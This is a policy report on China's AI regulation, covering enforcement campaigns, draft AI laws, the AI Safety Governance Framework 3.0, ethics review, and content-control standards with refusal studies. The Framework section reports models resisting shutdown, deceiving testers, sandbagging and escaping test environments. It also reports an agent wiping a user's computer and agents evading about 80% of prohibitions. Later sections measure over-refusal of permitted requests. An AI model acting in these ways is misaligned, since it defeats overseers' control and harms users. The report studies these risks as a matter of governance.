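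Regulators had similarly relaxed the 2023 generative AI rules after companies and scholars objected. Companies had a practical case against the human takeover requirement, but presumably nobody wanted to publicly defend offering virtual romantic partners to children. Regulators also kept some checks on the largest services. According to Chambers, one million registered users is one of the thresholds at which a companion service must undergo a security assessment.

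### Enforcement by campaign

The CAC does much of its visible enforcement through periodic campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clean and bright"), aimed mainly at AI providers and platforms. The police run parallel campaigns against people who use AI to spread false news. Oxford China Policy Lab found that the two agencies' responsibilities overlap and that it is unclear how they refer cases to each other.

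One CAC campaign in 2025 cleared 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months. That total includes much besides unlabelled AI content, and it is small for the Chinese internet, where people upload more than 130 million videos a day. In February 2026 the CAC announced that platforms had penalised more than 13,400 accounts and removed over 543,000 items. Those figures deserve some caution because they come from Claw Times, a website that cites an Oxford Global Society analysis but gives the wrong starting date for the labelling rules.

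In April 2026 regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI content properly. They used inquiries, correction orders and warnings, and also penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). These penalties are mild for large companies, partly because ministries can create only small fines through their own rules. Anything heavier has to come from another law.

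Some platforms do more than the state asks. The social media platform Rednote handled over a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 fake posts. Rednote has a commercial motive for this, since people use it to hear from other people. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina, by contrast, puts visible watermarks on what free users make and sells watermark-free output to paying subscribers. The labelling rules allow output without visible marks and don't prohibit charging for it.

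The hidden label is meant to identify AI content when the visible label is missing, but taking a screenshot removes it. Platforms then have to rely on detection software and human reviewers. In one comparison cited by Oxford China Policy Lab, commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI and 55% on real images with some AI editing. The software also wrongly flags human work as AI-made, and some digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they did the work. A stricter detection requirement would lead to more false accusations unless the software improved first.

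Regulators are also trying to make supervision more routine. Li reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the CAC has introduced a whistleblower hotline and plans regular inspections and a public blacklist of violators, and that other major cities and provinces are taking similar action.

### Why there is still no general AI law

The State Council promised in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans to submit a draft AI law to the legislature. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) noted that the public had not seen the draft. In 2025 the State Council committed only to "advancing legislative work" for AI's healthy development. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who led one of the scholarly drafts, argued that the government was changing its approach rather than giving up. Officials could add AI provisions to existing laws, keep issuing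 small regulations quickly, and leave a comprehensive law for later.

China's legislature added AI provisions to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment adopted in October 2025, which took effect in January 2026. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) linked the draft to the growing need for AI governance at a time when China had 515 million generative AI users, double the figure six months earlier. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research, data and computing power, improves ethics guidelines and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to AI Safety in China. These are tasks for the government, so the article gives AI a place in national law but places few new obligations on companies.

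The two institutions that would have to produce a general AI law described it with different urgency in 2026. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the State Council planned to "accelerate" comprehensive AI legislation. The legislature's programme, the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, but none on AI. It includes AI among the preparatory projects, alongside farm support and online violence, for research, drafting and possible review "as circumstances permit".

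On 3 November an NDRC official again promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The official spoke of building the "four beams and eight pillars" of AI law but gave no date.

Opponents of a general law think it would become outdated too quickly. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is more moderate, arguing in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026) that industries differ so much that a law covering all of them could become a list of empty principles. Zhi would wait until lawmakers better understand the technology, its uses and how well existing rules work. These conditions are sensible, but nobody has proposed a way to tell when lawmakers have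 met them.

Legal scholars have meanwhile written several drafts of their own:

- The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, which DigiChina carried in translation. In the second version, from April 2024, AI activities on a "negative list" would need a licence and the rest would only need registration.
- A scholars' draft followed in March 2024, with special rules for "critical AI", according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024).
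- Nanjing University scholars released a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026, less than half the length of those two, leaving the details to later regulations. They would ban large-scale unlawful surveillance, give rights to people affected by AI and restrict the state's own use of it.
- Zhejiang University's second version, released on 7 November 2026, concentrates on AI agents.

The Nanjing draft's limits on the state would be the most striking change, which is a good reason to doubt that lawmakers will adopt them. The Zhejiang draft deals with problems that companies already have. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, translated a news report that explains the draft using the example of takeaway food. If a user asks an AI agent only to compare prices at two restaurants, the agent would need new authorisation to go beyond that task by ordering or paying. The user could also suspend or revoke the authority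 already given.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

The five sets of rules impose duties on companies but leave much of compensation to general law. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI liability in 2026. Such an opinion guides judges in applying existing law, chiefly the Civil Code, and cannot replace a statute. Experts and local lawmakers interviewed in Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) wanted national law first to state that AI has no legal personality and that people bear the responsibility, and then to divide that responsibility among the provider of a service, the business that deploys it and the user.

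Cities and provinces are going ahead with their own AI laws, though these cannot settle liability for the whole country. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first in 2022, and in 2026 Guangdong, Jiangsu, Hangzhou, Nanjing and several other places were working on theirs. Jiangsu's draft would give people an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions that affect them in fields such as healthcare, finance and the courts. Hangzhou's includes measures against employers who use AI as a pretext for malicious layoffs. All these laws have "promotion" of the industry in their titles, which reflects local governments' usual enthusiasm for it, but the new ones contain more firm safety duties than those of 2022.

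### Acting after harm, or opening a trial

Angela Zhang describes two ways Chinese regulators can handle a technology before they have settled rules for it. Under trigger-based regulation, companies can go ahead, and regulators intervene when harm appears. With a sandbox, the state opens a limited trial, watches what happens and then decides whether to expand it.

Driverless taxis show how a sandbox works. A city permits a company to carry passengers in certain districts, usually with a safety driver at first. If the trial goes well, the city extends the area or lets the company remove the driver. Baidu began charging for fully driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that national lawmakers reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles in August 2026. The trials gave them several years of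 experience to draw on, and a bad accident during that time would have affected permits in the city where it happened first.

A regulatory sandbox works well for driverless taxis because they can only cause accidents in the district where they drive. It is less suited to a popular chatbot, which can't be confined to one area. The draft laws in Nanjing and Hangzhou would still allow limited trials of new technologies with uncertain risks, which could suit hospital software or delivery robots better than consumer apps.

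Trigger-based regulation is a more natural fit for general software. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, Chinese cybersecurity authorities issued several warnings about it. TC260 then published a 90-page report identifying 11 security threats from agents and proposing eight standards. Companion apps also reached the public before regulators wrote specific rules for them.

The theory that regulators permit first fits chatbots less well, because filing comes before launch. Regulators screen a new chatbot in advance for listed risks, many of which concern what it might say. The theory is closer to how they handle newer problems such as emotional dependence, where they tend to wait for evidence of harm.

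### The price of discretion

Critics object that regulators who can wait for harm can also act without much warning. The best-known example from the wider technology industry is the halting of Ant Group's share listing in 2020. In AI, Chambers cites the founder of Alien Chat, a companion service, who faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content that the AI generated. Pornography was illegal in China long before chatbots, but it was much less clear how far a developer is responsible for text that a model writes at a user's request.

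Enforcement is also uneven, and the evidence for this is stronger. Assessments vary between provincial offices, as does what platforms detect and punish. Oxford China Policy Lab concludes that regulators mostly check whether violations stay within a tolerable range, and run campaigns to remind everyone that they are watching. This is realistic for labelling, because perfect detection is impossible. But regulators publish no figure for the range, so a company within it this month cannot be sure it will still be within it next month.

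A company that disagrees with a regulator can in principle ask for an administrative review or go to court, but few would want to sue an agency that must approve their next product. Large companies can object while a rule is still in draft, and the changes to the generative AI and companion rules suggest that this works. Start-ups can also comment on drafts, but they are less likely to have contacts at the CAC.

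Supporters of the system can answer that discretion has often favoured companies. Regulators dropped requirements that industry could not meet, issued warnings when they could have closed services, and approved hundreds of chatbots in 2025. A detailed law written in 2023 would have locked in assumptions about AI that were wrong a year later. The standards also reduce uncertainty, since a company can check that it has 200 training examples for each risk before it applies.

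This answers the complaint about excessive strictness better than the one about unpredictability, because a lenient regulator can change its mind. Partly for that reason, some Chinese scholars want to put more of the system into law. The Academy's model law would limit licences to a published list. In the English extracts in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi recommends moving the rules on filing, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation when the time is right. Zhi's stated aim is to give the rules more authority and make them easier to enforce, so legislation that gave companies a proper right of appeal would probably also bring larger fines.

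## How official guidelines define AI safety and ethics

Some requirements that Chinese AI companies must meet began in non-binding documents. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has published every September since 2024. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the annual Cybersecurity Week. According to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a cyberspace research institute, a technical centre of the CAC, and companies and laboratories drafted it under the CAC's direction. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has 48 pages in Chinese, followed by an official English version.

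### Five principles

The drafters begin with five principles, given here under their official English names:

1. Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety. Regulators should leave companies room to make mistakes in supervised trials, but act promptly against threats to the public, national security or human survival.
2. Risk-oriented and agile governance. Regulators should track new risks, grade them and match the response to the grade.
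3. Integrating technology and management for coordinated response. Developers, service providers and users each have their own responsibilities.
4. Promoting openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits. The drafters name the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for this.
5. Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. AI should always stay under human control.

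The fifth principle includes Xi's April 2025 formula of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, which Chongqing's planners left out of their AI plan.

The introduction to the principles calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and the same sentence makes preventing safety risks the starting point and the goal. The introduction also calls for research into shared rules for "catastrophic risks", which go well beyond the three examples of risk in the Five-Year Plan.

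### Three classes of risk

Inherent risks come from the technology itself, meaning models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Many are familiar, such as made-up answers, bias and poisoned training data. But the drafters also warn that a model may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers or hide what it can do. They cite industry reports of models that rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or broke out of their test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores.

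The same list of inherent risks includes foreign export controls. The drafters accuse "individual countries" of maliciously cutting the global supply of AI chips, software and tools. An embargo does not seem inherent to the technology, but the word *anquan* is broad enough to include it.

Application risks arise when people use or misuse AI. For example, an agent with a legitimate task may choose to attack someone else's computer as the best way to complete it. Robots have a separate list of risks, from injuring a factory worker to making a lonely patient emotionally dependent.

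Secondary risks are AI's wider effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control. (The official translators render the Chinese term for this class, 衍生, as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in the next.) Loss of control therefore appears in more than one class. A model that disables its own off switch is an inherent risk, while AI in general escaping human control is a secondary risk, though it would presumably begin with a model doing something like that.

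### Grading and countermeasures

A risk's grade depends on the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent the system is and how many people or organisations use it. An autonomous agent that adjusts treatment in a thousand hospitals would score much higher on all three than a simple program that sorts one school's library books, and its operator should face stricter measures. Sheehan and Singer, who examined the same three factors in version 2.0, found the system ["high-level and a bit bureaucratic"](Sheehan and Singer).

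The framework gives each class of risk its own technical countermeasures, followed by a chapter of policy measures and separate advice for those who develop models, deploy applications, operate them and use them. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the cyberspace research institute describes three layers of testing, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Companies are also supposed to build safety into every step from design to retirement.

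Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official at the technical centre that helped write the text, told the same outlet that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's safeguards. These are three of the main things a third party would need to verify.

### Agents

AI agents get the most new attention. The appendix on managing their risks takes up nine pages in the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. The main text sorts these risks into four kinds. An agent may have too many permissions, or an impostor may use its identity. It may misunderstand its task or drift away from it. Attackers may tamper with the tools it uses. Its memory may store false information or leak private information.

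China Youth Daily's *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026) reports an example that Xu Ke of Tsinghua University gave at a computing conference in October. A student told an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for risky experiments. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data.

A speaker at the conference proposed four limits on AI agents. An agent could plan its work but not change its ultimate goal, and improve itself but not approve its own upgrades. It could use resources and tools, but not give itself more resources or wider permissions. These limits are hard to enforce because people instruct agents in ordinary language. Wei Tao, Ant Group's chief technology security officer, cited research in which agents could get around about 80% of prohibitions written that way, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's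 *如何管行为、管关系？* (2026).

### What changed between versions

Each version builds on the last, so the table shows what stands out in each and is not a full inventory.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons misuse | AI could help people obtain nuclear or biochemical weapons knowledge | Extremists could retrieve such knowledge through AI; developers should exclude it from training data | Attackers could build and spread autonomous cyber weapons |
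| Open-weight models | No substantial discussion | Flaws spread to products built on a model; criminals can train malicious versions | Users can strip out safeguards, and developers cannot patch every copy |
| Employment | A vague reference to changing views of work | Falling demand for traditional labour | Effects on social structure, among the secondary risks |
| Self-improving AI | AI might become self-aware | Self-awareness again | AI already shows signs of "recursive" self-improvement |
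| Loss of control | An extreme future scenario | Circuit breakers and final human authority over decisions | Documented cases of models resisting shutdown and deceiving testers |

The entries for the first two versions draw on Sheehan and Singer and on Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The Geopolitechs article calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual".

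The change on self-improvement is the most interesting. Engineers can measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, whereas self-awareness is a philosophical puzzle that a regulator can safely leave for later. The drafters describe recursive self-improvement as a trend that has already appeared, and they ask whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

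The guidelines also treat open-weight models more fairly than one might expect from a government that promotes them. They criticise closed models because the company that makes them sets the safety rules alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Open models let anyone inspect the safeguards, but also remove them. The interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) said that version 3.0 prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, and called these prohibitions red lines. Version 3.0 is advisory, so the effect of these prohibitions depends on what regulators do with them.

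### How an advisory text gains force

Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said in that interview that the Framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it as a ruler (标尺) to measure a company, so companies should measure themselves against it first. The English extracts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) translate the word as "benchmark". Wen adds that companies that follow the Framework's advice will earn their users' trust, but few users are likely to check whether a company follows it.

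TC260 also uses the Framework to develop standards. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the priorities TC260 published in April, which included grading, agents and AI safeguards.

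Local governments borrow from it too. Version 2.0 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and Chongqing's AI plan used both phrases ten months later.

The Framework also sometimes incorporates standards work already under way, as it did with agents. In July 2026, TC260 published a guide to deploying agents safely, and Southern Metropolis Daily reported two days before version 3.0 of the Framework came out that experts were already drafting a mandatory national standard on agents. That standard will matter more to companies than the Framework because they will have to follow it.

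Some risks also become less prominent by the time standards are written. A Chinese standards body's 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to AI Safety in China. Standards need to be testable, and it is easier to test whether a picture carries a label than whether a model is hiding its abilities.

### Four meanings of "controllable"

Chinese officials want AI to be "controllable" (可控), but they use the word to mean several things. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean that people can direct and stop the machine, which is what most foreign readers assume.

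Two of these meanings appear together in the summary of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI. Beijing Review reports that Xi called for systems to ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable", which is about managing risk. He also called for a home-grown "foundational software and hardware system", in CSET's translation. The usual Chinese phrase for this goal is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), roughly "self-reliant and controllable", and it means that no foreign government can cut off the supply.

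The meanings of "controllable" can conflict. A hospital running an American model on American chips would not be self-reliant even if a doctor checked every diagnosis and every ward had an off switch, while a domestic system could count as self-reliant even if nobody knew how to stop it. The foreign ministry's English wording of July 2026, "safe, secure and controllable", covers both senses of *anquan* but does not specify which kind of control the ministry means.

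### Do officials mean what alignment researchers mean?

The term "loss of control" (失控) looks less ambiguous. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use it for advanced AI that acts against human wishes and that people can no longer correct. Xi used the term about AI in a public speech in July 2026, for the first time as far as Arcesati knows. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American alignment institute MIRI, interpreted this as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI wants governments to agree on limits to advanced AI, so it has reason to hope for a Chinese partner.

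Arcesati is more doubtful, arguing that neither the speech nor other signals showed clearly that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Arcesati saw one hint of the narrower concern in Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks, because an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model's design.

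Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, considers the change more significant. When Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of the models as a distant problem and regulated applications. Now that the models are near the frontier, Lu argues, Beijing needs to take up international concerns if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can adopt a concern for diplomatic reasons before its leaders share it.

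Both experts wrote before version 3.0 appeared, and its text answers part of Arcesati's question. The drafters blame unreliable safeguards partly on insufficient "safety alignment" in training. They describe models that resist shutdown, deceive testers and underperform on purpose, all behaviours that alignment researchers study. TC260's experts evidently know this research and take it seriously. That doesn't tell us what the Politburo thinks, although the CAC supervised the drafting and is very unlikely to have approved a passage that contradicted Xi.

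Other Chinese specialists use the phrase for the more ordinary danger from attackers and careless users, and they see better permissions as the remedy. At the October conference Wei said that security people never worry about how wicked an agent is, because they see it as clever but naive and very easy to mislead. This description fits the agent that wiped the student's computer well enough, but it doesn't fit a model that hides its abilities from testers, since nobody misled that model.

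Officials can define loss of control as alignment researchers do and still give it fairly low priority. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, rated it "medium-low priority" in a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new risks.

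### From ethical principles to review committees

China's science ministry began a separate series of documents on AI ethics. In June 2019 an expert committee under the ministry, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, published eight principles for responsible AI: harmony and friendliness, fairness, inclusiveness, privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance.

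The committee's ethical norms of September 2021 were more detailed, with six basic norms and 18 for particular activities such as research, supply and use. The norm on control is concrete. It lets people decline an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and shut the system down. But the norms still included no procedure for researchers with ethically doubtful projects.

The science ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures on science and technology ethics review, which took effect in December 2023. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a review committee if their research involves ethically sensitive fields. An organisation without a suitable committee must ask another organisation's committee to review its research. The measures do not define "sensitive", so each organisation first decides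 for itself whether its research qualifies.

A committee needs at least seven members, including specialists in the technology, ethics and law, and someone from outside the organisation. It reviews research that involves human participants, personal information or laboratory animals, and other work that could endanger health, the environment or public order. For an AI project, the members look at where the data comes from and whether the algorithm is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable.

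Three kinds of AI project then go to outside experts for a second review:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or shape its opinions
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk

Suppose a company is developing software that sets insulin doses without a doctor. Its own committee reviews the plan first. Because the system is highly autonomous and a mistake could kill someone, the company must then apply to the local or sectoral authorities, who convene at least five experts with no ties to the company. If the experts object, the committee's approval is not enough for the company to proceed.

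Some AI systems that need no filing, such as a company's in-house tools, may still require an ethics review during development. The second category on the list, by contrast, closely resembles the CAC's test for which chatbots need filing. The measures let the authorities skip the second review where another approval process already checks for ethics, which spares companies some duplicate paperwork.

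Measures specifically on AI ethics review followed in 2026. The industry ministry's August 2025 draft kept the combination of internal committees and outside experts. It also proposed ethics service centres that could carry out reviews for other organisations, a sensible idea for start-ups that would struggle to find seven qualified people. In May 2026 TC260, the committee that writes AI security standards, also issued ethics guidelines.

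The weakness is that most members of a company's committee may be its own employees, who understand the project but have a conflict of interest. If the committee keeps classifying projects as harmless, outside experts will never review them. Filing at least involves a regulator from the start.

### The European comparison and the Confucian explanation

The European Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, two months before the Chinese principles. Six of the guidelines' seven requirements have close counterparts in the Chinese texts of 2019 and 2021: human oversight, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment. The Chinese principles place the seventh, transparency, under security and controllability, as something that helps people keep control of a system.

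The European and Chinese guidelines differ more in their foundations than in the principles they list. The European group derived its requirements from fundamental rights in the EU's treaties and charter, which people can invoke against their own governments. The Chinese norms of 2021 mention human rights but direct developers to put the public interest first, and they contain little about who may challenge the state's view of that interest. The Jamestown Foundation similarly criticizes China's proposals for global AI governance for stressing sovereignty and cooperation between states while giving little attention to anyone other than states.

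Confucianism is a popular explanation for such differences. On this account, Confucian thought treats people as members of families and communities whose relations should be harmonious, while European thought starts with individuals and their rights. Chinese ethicists would then ask how people and machines can live together well, and Europeans would ask what machines must never do to a person. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), by Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne, makes a careful version of this case. It compares the Chinese principles with the European guidelines and warns that the same words can reflect different ethical views, with "privacy" as the main example.

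The warning is fair, so similar lists cannot by themselves disprove the cultural explanation. But the Chinese documents give that explanation less support than one might expect. Harmony was listed first among the 2019 principles. The 2021 norms reduced it to a few words about people and machines within the norm on human welfare, and the five principles of the 2026 Framework don't mention it. If Confucian harmony were driving Chinese AI ethics, it should not fade as the texts become more practical.

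Harmony also has a more recent political source in "harmonious society," the party's slogan under Hu Jintao in the 2000s, which officials used to justify both welfare spending and the suppression of protest. An official who writes "harmony" in a policy document may be drawing on Confucius or, equally, on recent party language.

In an interview with Pekingnology, Xue, who chaired the committee behind the 2019 principles, attributes different attitudes to technology to historical experience. Xue says that Europe and America lived through the earlier industrial revolutions and remember how painful they were, whereas the same technologies were already mature when they reached China. Asked whether China's collective memory is more one of falling behind, Xue agrees that this fear exists but adds that being in the leading group brings its own challenge. This historical explanation for Chinese optimism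 about AI is no easier to test than explanations based on ancient philosophy.

South Korea is a useful comparison because it also has a strong Confucian tradition but is a democracy. Its general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to the European approach than to China's separate rules for each service. The shared tradition did not lead the two countries to the same institutions, and their political systems are a more likely reason for the difference.

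## Political content control in Chinese AI rules

China's political limits on chatbots come with tests that have set sample sizes and pass marks, whereas ethics committees judge each project on its merits. Article 4 of the 2023 generative AI rules requires services to uphold "core socialist values", a list of 12 ideals that the party adopted in 2012 and that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. It is hard to measure how well a chatbot upholds such broad values, so the article also prohibits specific content that engineers can test for, such as incitement to subversion, harm to the nation's image and anything that undermines social stability.

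China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the tests. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) directs providers to assess their services and submit the report when they file. It became the basis for a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard.

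### Thirty-one risks

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invading privacy, damaging someone's reputation or health |
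| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless medical or financial content |

Companies start with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, they check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains any of the first 29 risks, they may not use the source. They check again after collection, and then filter everything that remains. The standard also requires them to combine foreign and domestic data "reasonably", but does not define the word.

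TC260's 2024 document included two restrictions that the data and model chapters of the 2025 standard do not repeat. It barred companies from training on any information that China blocks online, and it required companies building on another company's model to choose one already on file. Under those chapters alone, a company could train on a blocked site if the sample were clean enough.

The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The library needs at least 200 keywords for each core-values risk and 100 for each type of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company chooses most of the keywords itself.

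The company also writes three banks of test questions and updates them monthly. One tests whether the model produces prohibited content, with at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs.

### Testing a chatbot before filing

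Suppose the Shanghai company that trained its own chatbot is preparing to file. The pass marks below come from the standard, but the results are invented.

| Check | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 1,000 pages from an overseas news archive | At most 5% prohibited | 62 pages (6.2%) | Company drops the archive |
| 4,000 items of filtered training text, read by people | At least 96% clean | 3,880 (97%) | Pass |
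| 10% of all training text, checked by software | At least 98% clean | 98.6% | Pass |
| Answers to 1,000 test questions, read by people | At least 90% clean | 934 (93.4%) | Pass |
| Answers to 1,000 test questions, checked by software | At least 90% clean | 921 (92.1%) | Pass |
| 300 questions to refuse | At least 95% refused | 294 (98%) | Pass |
| 300 questions to answer | At most 5% refused | 36 (12%) | Fail |

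The chatbot is too cautious, perhaps because its keyword filter reacts to every mention of a leader or a province. Silence on politics is therefore not a safe strategy for a general chatbot, which has to know the acceptable answer. The engineers narrow the filter and retrain the model. It now refuses 11 of the 300 questions it should answer and 289 of the 300 it should refuse, so it passes both tests. (The maker of a specialised model, say for tax advice, has an easier way out, because it can move topics outside the model's field to the list of questions to refuse.)

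Chongqing's AI plan sets its two binding targets at the same 5% and 90%, so the city has mostly promised that local companies will meet a standard regulators already apply.

The pass marks would allow a model to fail every question on subversion. The main bank needs only 50 questions on each core-values risk out of 2,000, and the refusal bank only 20 out of 500, so a model that got everything else right would score about 97.5% on the main test and 96% on refusals, enough to pass both. A regulator would be unlikely to overlook this in practice. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

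### What Chinese models decline to answer

Pan and Xu's 2026 study in PNAS Nexus asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered events censored on social media, people and events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

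The error rates are less clear-cut. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, as when a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for OpenAI's models, but Baichuan and ChatGLM were within OpenAI's range at about 8%. The scoring method agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so only DeepSeek's rate is clearly higher than the others.

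Most of these models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June of that year. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. They gave all the versions, in English, to four Chinese and four American models.

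| Refusals when the request concerned | China | A foreign democracy | A fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When asked about petitions in Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user towards official channels.

Earlier research co-written by Pan found that Chinese social media censors often tolerated criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study follow this pattern only in part. They refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government. But they also refused 42% of requests for criticism that involved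 no organising, much of which the social media censors might have allowed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may block too much because regulators punish them for blocking too little. The standard's limit on refusals should discourage this, but its list of subjects a model must be able to discuss does not mention criticism of the government, so a company's model can refuse to write such criticism and still pass.

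Overall refusal rates can easily obscure political content control. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked models' responses to material from Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China, so someone who used it for homework or recipes might never see one. Users can also run into a refusal by accident. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong are nearby.

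Explicit refusals are also a poor measure of the models' caution in Chinese. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the models' extra caution about China shrank by 42 percentage points, partly because they often deflected without refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. Such answers made up 23% of political responses in Chinese and 2% in English.

### Deliberate filtering or biased training data?

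A model can avoid a subject because its makers trained it to, or because its training text left the subject out. Chinese censors remove reports of protests from the web before anyone can train a model on them, and state media publish plenty of other material.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a study in Nature, measured how much training data alone can shift a model's answers. They found long stretches of wording from state-coordinated news in 3.1 million documents of a large open training set. These made up only 1.6% of its Chinese documents, but were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They then further trained Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government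 than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

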